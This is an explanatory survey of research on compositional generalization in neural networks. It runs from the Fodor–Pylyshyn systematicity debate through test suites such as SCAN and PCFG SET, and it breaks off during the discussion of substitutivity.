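# Compositional generalization research and the GenBench taxonomy of generalization

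## What compositional generalization is and why it was disputed

Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", even without having heard it before. This is an example of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules that each occurred in training. People rely on it constantly, because most of the sentences they hear are new to them. Researchers have disputed since 1988 whether artificial neural networks, the programs behind machine translation and chatbots, also have this ability. Philosophers and cognitive scientists long argued the question largely from first principles. Since about 2015 researchers have mostly run tests, and in 2022–2023 twenty authors sorted such tests, along with many other studies of generalization in language technology, into a taxonomy called GenBench.

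### The principle of compositionality

The principle of compositionality, as the linguist Barbara Partee defines it, says that what an expression means depends on what its parts mean and on how grammar puts them together. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, points out that everyone reads the principle as also saying, though it is unstated, that nothing else plays a role. So "brown cat" gets its meaning only from "brown", "cat" and the English rule for putting an adjective before a noun. This is a stock example of Szabó's, which Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) borrowed for a study of neural networks, *Compositionality decomposed*. Idioms such as "kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, are the usual exception to the principle.

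On its own, this principle rules out nothing. Imagine a phrase book that lists "brown dog", "black cat" and a few thousand other phrases, each as a single item with its own translation. The items have no parts, so the principle holds trivially for all of them, yet a reader who knew only this book could not translate an unlisted phrase such as "brown cat". Theo Janssen proved a general version of this point in 1983. For any set of expressions that a computer program could list, and any meanings assigned to them, some grammar makes those meanings compositional, provided one may choose the grammar freely.

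The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compositionality* (2004, revised November 2025) presents a companion to Janssen's result, by Wlodek Zadrozny, that keeps the grammar fixed and changes the meanings. Zadrozny replaces the old meaning m(s) of each string s with a new one, μ(s), which is itself a function. The new meanings are compositional because μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t)), so the meaning of two strings in a row is the first string's meaning applied to the second's. Applying the new meaning of a string to the string itself gives back the old meaning, μ(s)(s) = m(s), so even arbitrarily assigned meanings can be recovered from a compositional system.

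Researchers therefore cannot say whether a system is compositional until they define what counts as a part, a rule and a meaning. Hupkes and colleagues add that the principle describes languages and does not specify what a person or a program must do to count as compositional. They attribute much of the later disagreement about neural networks to these omissions.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

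A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal that depends on the sum. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signals passing through it, and training changes the weights until the network produces the desired outputs. In the 1980s, a growing number of researchers, called connectionists, proposed that the mind works this way.

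In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older, "classical" view that the mind processes symbols, roughly as an ordinary computer does. Its two defining claims are that complex thoughts literally contain simpler thoughts as parts, and that mental operations respond to the form of what they operate on. They contrasted this view with connectionism using two toy machines that both infer "A" from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes down P. This rule covers every P and Q, including ones the machine has never handled. The connectionist machine has a unit labelled "A and B" whose activity excites a unit labelled "A". The "A and B" unit has no parts, even though its label seems to, and the network would run exactly the same if all the labels were swapped around.

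The argument starts from the observation that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who memorized sentences from a phrase book could know one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the connection between such abilities systematicity. They argued that thought is systematic too, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Experimenters have since given the word a narrower sense that they can test, which is the ability to recombine known parts and rules that never occurred together in training.

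In a classical mind, if two thoughts consist of the same three parts combined by the same rule, whatever produces one must be able to produce the other. In a network with a separate unit for each thought, nothing connects the two thoughts, so one can exist without the other. The network's thoughts form a list, and a list can contain any collection of items. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or could make the inference only from premises acquired on a Tuesday, whereas real minds do not have gaps of that kind.

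Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that a connectionist can easily build a network with a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". They argued that stipulating systematicity does not explain it, and that connectionists need to identify a mechanism that produces only systematic networks. The only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture. They accepted that a network might implement a classical system, as circuits implement a program, but argued that the classical theory would then explain the systematicity and the network would only describe how the system is implemented.

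Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because that argument doesn't depend on human capacity being unbounded. Older versions argued from productivity, the ability in principle to understand endlessly many sentences, and concluded that people must build meanings from parts. Connectionists denied that human capacity is unbounded, pointing to how quickly people get lost in nested clauses. In experiments, productivity means the ability to handle sequences longer than any seen in training.

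Their premise is a little less certain than they suggested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". It also notes that people may work out a new sentence from familiar whole sentences as well as from the words in them. This second possibility matters for networks because they might handle many new sentences through their resemblance to stored examples.

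### The connectionist reply

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) pointed out that the 1988 argument, if it worked, would show that no network can have a compositional semantics. But everyone in the dispute, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepted that a network can implement a classical computer, and such a network does have a compositional semantics. The argument applies equally to these networks, so it must contain a faulty step.

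Chalmers argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn mishandled distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units represents each concept and each unit takes part in many concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn analyzed the case of one unit per concept, then remarked that spreading a concept over several units changes nothing relevant. Connectionists think it changes nearly everything, because the pattern for a concept can move or vary with its place in a larger structure.

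Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 0) and the pattern for the girl is (0, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding up the patterns of its words, then, leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same pattern, (1, 1). If the first two units are instead reserved for whoever does the loving and the last two for whoever receives it, the first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0), and the same pattern for John occurs in both. This is the simplest case of the tensor product scheme that Paul Smolensky published in 1990, which multiplies the pattern for a word by a pattern for its role. Chalmers cites two other models that use the same freedom. In Jeffrey Elman's network, a word affects the internal state differently depending on its position in the sentence, and Jordan Pollack's stores whole tree structures as patterns of activity.

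Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that connectionists were building structured representations into networks, so the two camps could hardly be disagreeing about structure. But Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that distributed representations either fail to support systematic operations or merely implement the classical idea. Chalmers countered with an experiment in which networks performed structure-sensitive operations directly on distributed patterns, quite unlike a classical machine. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution, which he described as vectors that encode classical trees.

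Chalmers seems to be right that, logically, the 1988 argument does not show that networks must fail. But the demand for a mechanism remains. In Smolensky's scheme, the designer supplies the roles. Chalmers conceded that movable representations permit compositional semantics without guaranteeing it, and that the standard early networks did not have it.

### How the dispute became empirical

By the mid-1990s, there were many models that supposedly met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen and says it was generally unclear whether they did. This was partly because the question of whether a network can be systematic had become one about what a clever designer could build. It is more useful to ask whether a network becomes systematic by learning from examples, because researchers can control the examples.

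In 1994, Robert Hadley graded systematicity by what the training data contain, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recount in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations in which every word keeps a grammatical position it had in training. For example, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic learner can also do this in sentences with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner also handles words in positions they never had in training, such as a name used as the object of a verb when it had appeared only as the subject. Hadley thought this level was closest to what people do.

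Experiments measure behavior, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about what goes on inside a mind. Vegner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from animal psychology. Researchers once took success at matching pairs of shapes as evidence that an animal grasps the relation "same" or "different", until others showed that certain animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were. A network may likewise pass a test of systematicity by using a shortcut, or fail one despite having the right representations because another part of the system interferes.

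Meanwhile, neural networks became good at language. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, argues that networks must go beyond their training data, since machine translation would otherwise be inexplicable, and that the open question is how they do it. In his view, linguistic productivity need not come from systematic rules. Hupkes and colleagues still found little consensus at that time and proposed splitting the question into five tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if large language models handle new sentences without compositional processing, then human fluency with new sentences is weaker evidence that people process language compositionally.

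### Training sets, test sets and what a random split can hide

In such an experiment, researchers divide their examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its performance. Many of the experiments use sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one or a command into a list of actions. The model's encoder processes the input, and its decoder produces the output piece by piece.

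Three neural network designs appear repeatedly in this research. A recurrent network processes words one at a time, and its internal state after each word depends on that word and the previous state. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every short window of neighboring words, and stacks layers so that the upper ones cover longer stretches. A transformer uses attention, a learned calculation of how much information each position should draw from each of the others, instead of processing the input word by word. Most large language models are transformers.

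Data is usually split into training and test sets at random, which can be badly misleading when testing for compositional generalization. Suppose a network must translate a tiny language whose ten colors, ten animals and ten verbs form 1,000 sentences like "brown cat sleeps". A random 800 are used for training and the other 200 for testing. Each pair of color and animal occurs in ten sentences, about eight of which are in the training set. A network could memorize the hundred pairs as if they were single words and learn only to attach a verb to each. If "brown cat sleeps" is new to it, it has still seen "brown cat" with other verbs, so it will almost certainly get all 200 test sentences right without having learned how colors combine with animals.

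A different split of the same data reveals the defect. If we hold out all ten sentences with "brown cat" and train on the other 990, the training data still shows "brown" with nine other animals and "cat" with nine other colors. The memorizing learner has no entry for "brown cat" and gets all ten sentences wrong, while a learner with the rule gets them all right.

The random split is an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test, meaning its training and test data come from the same distribution. The second test is out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) because its test data come from a different distribution, which can differ from the training distribution in several ways. The distinction between the tests matters for safety because deployed systems receive inputs that their training did not cover, and a high score on a random split gives developers little idea of how a system will handle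 those inputs.

A harsher version of the test would show the learner "cat" only on its own and then ask for "brown cat sleeps". Baroni grants that a learner could reasonably conclude from such data that "cat", unlike the other words, does not combine at all, so a failure there is harder to interpret than a failure on the withheld pair.

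## The first tests: spelled-out arithmetic, lookup tables and SCAN, 2015–2019

Most of the early tests used tiny artificial languages, because whoever writes the grammar knows the correct output for every input and can choose exactly which combinations to leave out of training. This is very hard to do with real English.

### Arithmetic in words

In 2016 Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, introduced a language of arithmetic expressions written in words. It has a word for every whole number from minus ten to ten, and words for addition, subtraction and the two brackets. A typical sentence is "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", and its meaning is the answer, 2. Arithmetic has no idioms or ambiguous words, so most of the difficulty comes from the nested brackets.

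In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained networks on sums of one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested them on every length up to nine. The tests included two lengths skipped in training, three and six, and two longer than any in training, eight and nine.

The experimenters gave one kind of network the bracket structure of each sum, so it did not have to discover that structure itself. This kind of network combines the contents of the innermost brackets into a single vector (a list of numbers), then treats that vector as a part of the next bracket out. Six of eight such networks classified one sum as larger than, smaller than or equal to another with 98–99% accuracy, and the other two performed at chance.

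Recurrent networks received the brackets as ordinary words and had to output the answer. Of 20 simple recurrent networks, three could not handle even sums of three numbers, and it was unclear whether the rest had learned anything about the structure. Most of the 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have learned gates that control how much of the previous state is kept at each step, generalized to new lengths. Their errors grew with length, and they did much worse on sums that nest to the right, such as 5 − (3 − (2 + 1)), than on sums that nest to the left.

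The 2017 paper calls the GRUs' decline mild, but Hupkes and colleagues, reviewing the same result in 2019, wrote that performance deteriorates quickly. Both descriptions fit the results because the measure, average squared error, has no pass mark.

### Diagnostic classifiers

A right answer does not reveal how the network got it. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema considered two procedures that both give correct answers. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results for later. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total for the whole sum, and remembers whether the current bracket is to be added or subtracted. The two predict different intermediate values for "( five minus ( ( two minus three ) plus seven ) )":

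| After the word | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | −1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | −1 |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 |

To find out which procedure a trained GRU resembled, they ran it on many sums and recorded its hidden state, the activity of its internal units, after every word. They then trained two very simple models, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the two columns of such a table from the hidden states, one column each. If a classifier predicts its column well, the hidden state contains that information. The classifiers were linear, so they could only take weighted sums of the units' activity. This was meant to ensure that they read off values already present instead of computing the values themselves.

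On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predictions for the cumulative procedure correlated with the true values at 0.95, against 0.52 for the recursive one. The GRU therefore seems to have kept something like a running total. However, the classifier did poorly on sums that nest to the right, and its predictions changed smoothly where the procedure's values jump. The method also can't establish that a network uses the information that can be read from its state. Still, it partly answers the complaint of Vegner and colleagues that behavior alone cannot show what a network represents.

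### Logical inference

Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, gave a network pairs of logical statements built from six variables and the words "and", "or" and "not". The network had to choose which of seven relations held between the two statements: the first implies the second, the second implies the first, they are equivalent, they are exact opposites, they cannot both be true, they cannot both be false, or none of these. For example, "p3" implies "p3 or p2", and "not (not p1 and not p2)" is equivalent to "p1 or p2".

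Bowman and colleagues trained two tree-structured networks on statements with up to four logical words and tested them on statements with up to twelve. Both networks exceeded 98% accuracy on new short statements, then declined gradually as the statements got longer. The more powerful network did better on short statements but declined faster, so a test on short statements alone would have favored the network that did worse on long ones. The researchers suspected that the more powerful network had learned many particular sentence shapes instead of a general way to combine terms.

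Both networks again had the structure built in. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, gave the same task to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another gated recurrent network, which read the brackets as words. When trained on statements with at most four logical words, the LSTM lost 10 points of accuracy on statements with five, while no tree-shaped network lost more than 4.4. When trained on statements with up to six, it lost only 3 points just beyond the training range. So the LSTM could learn the structure from the brackets, but it needed more and longer examples.

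In *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, Mul and Zuidema (2019) made the language harder by adding "all", "some", nouns and verbs, as in "all Germans love all Romans". They used an automatic theorem prover to determine the correct relations and trained on fewer than 30,000 of about 40 million possible pairs. On new pairs, the GRU reached 96.0% and the LSTM 94.6%, slightly above the 94.1% of the best tree-shaped network, although the recurrent networks received no information about sentence structure.

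A GRU trained on sentences of five, seven and eight words scored 90.4% on sentences of six and nine words. But every network did badly when trained on sentences of five to seven words and tested on sentences of eight or nine, so part of the GRU's success may have come from interpolating between lengths it had seen in training.

To test the GRU on new words, Mul and Zuidema gave it word vectors pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. Replacing "children" with "kids" lowered accuracy only from 98.3% to 91.9%, but replacing "hate" with "detest" lowered it from 97.4% to 48.2%. When they replaced all five nouns with related ones, such as "Parisians" for "Romans", the GRU still scored 86.7%. With animals, religious groups or Americans as the new nouns, it scored between 56% and 59%. Mul and Zuidema point out that these scores are far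 above chance for seven relations, but they are not much above the 51.3% that a model ignoring word order scored on the original test. The results are good evidence that recurrent networks do more than memorize, but weaker evidence that the GRU had learned rules that apply to any noun.

### Lookup tables

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) tried to test composition alone. A lookup table arbitrarily pairs each of the eight three-digit binary strings, from 000 to 111, with an output string, so a network can only memorize the table. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, then applying g and then c to 000 gives 101. The network must output both results in order, 010101. Eight tables give 64 ordered pairs, and for each pair Liška and colleagues held out two of the eight inputs for testing.

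To check that a recurrent network could solve the task, they first designed a code for its hidden state by hand and trained the state to follow it. That network got 96% of all single and paired lookups right without having seen any pairs in training. They then trained 50,000 networks of the same design from examples alone. The average network got 19.6% of the held-out items right. About 2% scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%.

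Liška and colleagues retrained 1,000 times from the starting weights of a perfect network, and the odds of success were no better than from the starting weights of a failed one. They concluded that the random order of the training examples must determine whether a network succeeds.

Even the successful networks were not fully compositional. They seem to have treated a prompt such as "gc" as the name of a single task, and networks did poorly on pairs of tables that had never occurred together. Suitable weights exist, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

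### Guiding attention

Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, suspected that networks fail because nothing in training distinguishes meaningful chunks of the input from accidental ones. They used networks with attention, which at each output step distribute a total weight of 1 over the input words. For the prompt "001 t1 t2", the weight should fall first on the input 001, then on table t1, then on table t2. They added a penalty to the training objective for looking elsewhere:

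L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢₜ log âᵢₜ

Here T is the number of output steps, âᵢₜ is the weight that the network gives word i at step t, and aᵢₜ is the desired weight, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for all others. A step adds nothing to the sum if all the weight is on the right word, and about 0.69 if half of it is.

They also made the test harder by holding out some pairs of tables entirely and showing two of the tables only on their own. Without guidance, no network design averaged above 30% on the held-out data. With guidance, the networks were almost perfect on new inputs and new pairs, and a little worse on the two tables that had never appeared in pairs. On longer chains of tables, however, their attention became less focused and their accuracy dropped quickly. When the experimenters supplied the correct attention at test time, accuracy was nearly perfect again even on very long chains,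 so the networks could apply the tables but had trouble working out which one came next.

In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019), Joris Baan and colleagues analyzed the guided networks and found small groups of strongly connected units with specific functions. They calculated that 26 units would be enough for a perfect solution.

This method requires someone to label where the network should attend, and such labels rarely exist for real tasks. *Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for them by changing the network's design. In an ordinary encoder-decoder network, the decoder starts from a summary of the whole input. In the new design, an extra component picks exactly one input word per step, and the decoder receives only that word's vector. This network scored 100% on all three kinds of held-out data, whereas a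 standard network scored 38%, 43% and 8%.

Korrel and colleagues also changed the correct answers in the training data for three of the eight inputs to one pair of tables. In the middle of training, some of their networks gave the regular answer for all eight inputs, and only later memorized the three exceptions. Standard networks memorized the exceptions without that phase. Applying a general rule to cases that the training data marks as exceptions is called overgeneralization, and here it was a sign that the networks had learned a rule.

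### SCAN

The best known of these tests is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built from simple navigation commands. The network receives a command and must output the corresponding actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
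| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| run after jump twice | JUMP JUMP RUN |

The SCAN grammar allows 20,910 commands, which are built from 13 words and translate into sequences of 6 possible actions. "Walk", "run" and "look" follow the same rules as "jump". Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks in each experiment and measured sequence accuracy, the share of test items whose entire output is correct.

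On a random split with 80% of the commands used for training, the best configuration scored 99.8%. Accuracy was about 93% with only 4% of the commands in training, and 54% with 2%. Lake and Baroni stress this generalization from little data as a positive result. But they also found that, even at 2%, every part of a test command on either side of an "and" or "after" also occurred in the training set, eight times on average.

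Their length split tests productivity. The training set contained all commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set those that need 24 to 48. The best configuration scored 20.8%, and almost all its correct answers were on the shortest test items. To check whether the networks were stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions. The best configuration then rose to 60.2%, but the configuration that did best across all the experiments rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

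For the "jump" split, the training data included "jump" only on its own, though very often, along with all the commands for the other verbs. The networks then had to execute commands such as "jump twice", and the best configuration scored 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, because the action LTURN also appears in the output of commands such as "walk left". The networks had therefore been trained on LTURN in many contexts but on JUMP in only one. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

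Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38% with 8 such commands and 88% with 32. A learner with a rule for "twice" should not need them. In a small English–French translation experiment, Lake and Baroni invented the adjective "daxy" and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" to the training data. The network then had to translate eight simple sentences with "daxy", such as "he is daxy", and got only one right. It got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

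### Disputes over what SCAN measures

Joost Bastings and colleagues replied in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. Loula and SCAN's creators, Baroni and Lake, granted in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) that the "jump" result arguably shows trouble learning a new word quickly more than trouble with composition. They therefore designed splits in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the combination is new, a purer test of systematicity.

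The network scored 98.4% when its training data left out only "jump around right" but included "around right" with other verbs. It scored 2.5% when the data left out "around right" with every verb, although it had seen "around left" and other commands with "right". On the equivalent test with "opposite right", whose outputs are shorter, it scored 47.6%. More surprisingly, it scored only 23.5% when the data left out plain commands such as "jump right", although it had seen longer ones such as "jump around right".

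The network learned "jump around right" from commands containing "look around right", but it needed 64 of them to reach about 70% accuracy and 512 to reach its peak. Loula and colleagues took the slow climb as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about one pattern instead of inferring a rule. Korrel and colleagues' design leveled off after 16 examples. With no such examples, it scored 36%, against 0.26% for a standard network. Most of its errors arose because "around" had appeared only next to "left" in training, so it had learned to turn left whenever a command contained "around". This reading is wrong but consistent with the training data.

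Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, ran an ordinary convolutional network on the same splits.

| Split | Best recurrent network, Lake and Baroni or Loula and colleagues | Convolutional network, Dessì and Baroni |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | 100% |
| Length | 20.8% | near 0% |
| "Turn left" | 90.3% | nearly perfect |
| "Jump" | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| "Around right" | 2.5% | 56.7% |

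The convolutional network's errors did not cluster around particular words, as they should have if it had learned some rules and missed others. For example, it executed "jump left after walk" correctly but failed on "jump left after run". Dessì and Baroni concluded that it generalized considerably without anything like rules, and that the line between pattern matching and composition may be less sharp than people assume. Other designs soon raised SCAN scores too, including the one in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019).

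### Why the field could not agree

By 2019, good experiments supported both sides. GRUs handled nested sums and logical inference fairly well but failed badly on the "jump" split. One reason for the mixed results, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, is that each test was based on a different idea of compositionality. The arithmetic language measures whether a network can handle nesting, lookup tables measure whether it reuses functions it has already learned, and the "jump" split measures whether it can learn from a single context how a new word combines with others. There is no particular reason to expect a network that does one of these things to do the others.

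The tests also scored errors differently. A GRU that answers 2.1 when the right answer is 2 has done well at arithmetic, but a network that gets 47 of 48 SCAN actions right has failed the item. Researchers also interpreted scores differently. Lake and Baroni expected a system with rules to succeed on all cases or none, so they took a score of 88% after 32 examples as evidence against rules, whereas Mul and Zuidema took 86.7% on new nouns as evidence of compositional ability.

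These results are nearly impossible to compare because the languages, networks and standards of success changed from one study to the next. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ran all five of their tests on one artificial language, PCFG SET, using the same three kinds of network.

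## Five tests of compositionality on one artificial language, 2019–2020

Dieuwke Hupkes, Verna Dankers and Mathijs Mul of the University of Amsterdam wrote *Compositionality decomposed* with Elia Bruni of Pompeu Fabra University. They thought no single task could cover every notion of compositionality, so they defined five abilities without reference to any task and then built a test for each.

Hupkes and colleagues designed an artificial language with nothing to learn except composition, because results on natural language are hard to interpret. Modeling English involves so much besides composition that a network may fail to combine words correctly only because its training data contained too weak a signal. If it succeeds, it may have relied on memorized phrases and rules of thumb.

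### How PCFG SET works

The language has the name PCFG SET. PCFG stands for the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates the inputs, which is a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. SET stands for "string edit task". Each input names one or more functions and the strings of symbols to apply them to, and the correct output is the string that results. There are ten functions:

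| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| copy | leaves the string unchanged | copy A B C D → A B C D |
| reverse | reverses the order | reverse A B C D → D C B A |
| shift | moves the first symbol to the end | shift A B C D → B C D A |
| swap | exchanges the first and last symbols | swap A B C D → D B C A |
| repeat | writes the string twice | repeat A B → A B A B |
| echo | writes the last symbol once more | echo A B C → A B C C |
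| append | puts the second string after the first | append A B , C → A B C |
| prepend | puts the second string before the first | prepend A B , C → C A B |
| remove_first | keeps only the second string | remove_first A B , C → C |
| remove_second | keeps only the first string | remove_second A B , C → A B |

The first six functions take one string, and the other four take two strings with a comma between them. The language needs no brackets, because the number of strings that each function takes determines the structure. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" works out as follows:

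1. "Append" takes two strings. The first is the result of "swap F G H" and the second is the result of "repeat I J".
2. "Swap F G H" exchanges F and H, which gives H G F.
3. "Repeat I J" gives I J I J.
4. "Append H G F , I J I J" puts the two results together, which gives H G F I J I J.

Functions can nest to any depth because the result of one can serve as the input to another. To make the nesting about as complex as in real sentences, Hupkes and colleagues tuned the probabilities of their grammar until the length and nesting depth of its inputs matched those of sentences in the English half of a large translation dataset. Training inputs have 18 words and symbols and 5 functions on average, and at most 71 words and symbols and 35 functions.

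The dataset contains about 100,000 different input–output pairs, with 85% used for training, 5% for choosing the best version of each network and 10% for testing. The strings written out in the inputs draw on 520 symbols and have at most five symbols each. None of these strings occurs twice, so a network gains nothing by memorizing the answer to "reverse A B C". Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, explains that the rules were meant to be the only link between the training data and the test data.

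### The networks and their scores

Hupkes and colleagues tested an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer, all encoder-decoder models with settings taken from translation systems. The LSTM read each input in both directions and could use attention when producing the output. Most of the convolutional network's 15 layers combined information from windows of three neighboring positions. The transformer had six layers and could relate any two positions directly. For each experiment that needed new training, the researchers trained each model three times, with different starting weights and a different order of examples each time.

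The tests used sequence accuracy, as on SCAN, and a consistency score. The consistency score is the share of input pairs that get the same output, out of all the pairs that should, whether or not that output is correct. A test can therefore measure, for example, whether a network treats two words as synonyms, even if the network is not very good at the task.

| Test | Measure | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
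|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random split | accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | accuracy | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | accuracy | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, both synonyms common | consistency | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, one synonym rare | consistency | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | consistency | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralization | highest share of exceptions answered by the rule | 68% | 79% | 88% |

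On the ordinary test set, all three networks correctly answered every input that contained only one function. Their accuracy fell as the length, depth of nesting or number of functions in the input increased.

Hupkes and colleagues compared the functions by using the same complicated inputs and changing only the function at the front. "Repeat" was hard for every network, probably because it doubles the length of the output. "Reverse" was hard for the LSTM and the convolutional network, but the transformer found it no harder than "echo" or "swap". Hupkes and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's design, which does not tie it to the order of neighboring symbols.

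### Systematicity: pairs of functions that never met in training

The ordinary test set already contains many new combinations, but the systematicity test isolates pairs of functions that were never adjacent in training. Hupkes and colleagues picked four pairs, "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap", and excluded every sequence containing any of them from the training data. This left 82,000 sequences for training and 10,000 for testing. The two functions in a pair could still occur in the same training sequence if something separated them. For example, "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D" could appear in training, but "reverse repeat remove_second A B , C D" could not.

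All three networks did much worse than on the random split. The transformer lost 20 points, the LSTM 26 and the convolutional network 29. This surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because they had designed the language so that even the ordinary test should require systematic recombination.

They suggest two explanations. Removing the four pairs also removes many examples of the functions in them, so the networks may have learned those functions less well. Alternatively, the networks may combine parts systematically but use larger parts than the grammar does. For example, if "repeat copy" is common in training, a network may learn to apply it as one operation, and could then process "repeat copy swap echo" as two familiar pairs instead of four functions.

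Such a network would do well on a random split, because ten functions form only 100 ordered pairs and the training data contain plenty of examples of each. This is the same weakness as in the "brown cat" example.

Part of the drop may simply be due to length. A sequence with many functions is more likely to contain one of the four pairs, so the test items are probably longer than average, and the networks did worse on long sequences anyway. The transformer's scores also varied by pair, with 80% on both "append remove_second" and "repeat remove_second", 73% on "append swap" and 53% on "swap repeat". These differences are far larger than those between training runs. Hupkes and colleagues used the same four pairs every time, so another choice might have given a noticeably different average.

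### Productivity: more functions than in training

For the productivity test, Hupkes and colleagues trained the networks on 81,000 sequences with up to eight functions and tested them on 11,000 sequences with nine or more. Training sequences averaged 4.3 functions, and test sequences averaged 11.5.

The transformer got half of the test items right, and the other two networks got less than a third. However, long sequences are harder even for a network that has seen many of them, because they offer more chances to make a mistake. Hupkes and colleagues therefore compared each network with one of the same design that had trained on the ordinary data, which include some long sequences. They made this comparison separately for each length, depth and number of functions.

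The transformer did worse without long training examples at every number of functions, so it had trouble going beyond what it had seen. The comparison is less clear for the LSTM and the convolutional network, which scored about the same on sequences with a given number of functions whether or not their training data had included such sequences. When Hupkes and colleagues grouped the sequences by length instead, both networks did worse without long examples. They were also about as inaccurate on test sequences of 20 words and symbols as on those of 50. Their low productivity scores therefore partly reflect a general difficulty with many functions.

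On SCAN, some networks had improved when experimenters forced them to produce an output of the right length. To test whether networks were also stopping too early here, Hupkes and colleagues counted how many wrong answers were fragments of the right one. These made up 22% of the LSTM's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's, so most of the errors had other causes.

### Substitutivity: new names for old functions

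According to the principle of compositionality, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the meaning of a sentence, because the sentence's structure and the meanings of its parts stay the same. Philosophers know of exceptions. "Plato was bald" means the same as "baldness was an attribute of Plato", but Peter Geach pointed out that one can't replace the first with the second in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". Sentences about beliefs can also be exceptions, since someone may believe a statement without believing an equivalent one. Hupkes and colleagues set such cases aside and studied when a network treats two words as synonyms.

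They gave each of four functions, "swap", "repeat", "append" and "remove_second", a second name, such as "swap_syn". In the easier version of the test, they replaced half of all occurrences of each function with its new name, so both names appeared equally often and in similar contexts. In the harder version, the new name appeared only in inputs with no other function. It occurred in 0.1% of the training examples, or about once for every 400 uses of the old name, by Hupkes's estimate. They then measured how often a network gave the same output after they replaced one name with the other in an input.

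In the easier version, the transformer and the convolutional network were almost perfectly consistent, but the LSTM changed its answer in a fifth of cases. Hupkes and colleagues found a similar difference in the networks' word vectors, which they compared by cosine distance (0 for vectors that point in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles). The average distance between the two names was 0.08 in the transformer, 0.14 in the convolutional network and 0.36 in the LSTM. Unrelated functions were between 0.78 and 0.96 apart, so even the LSTM had learned that the names were related.

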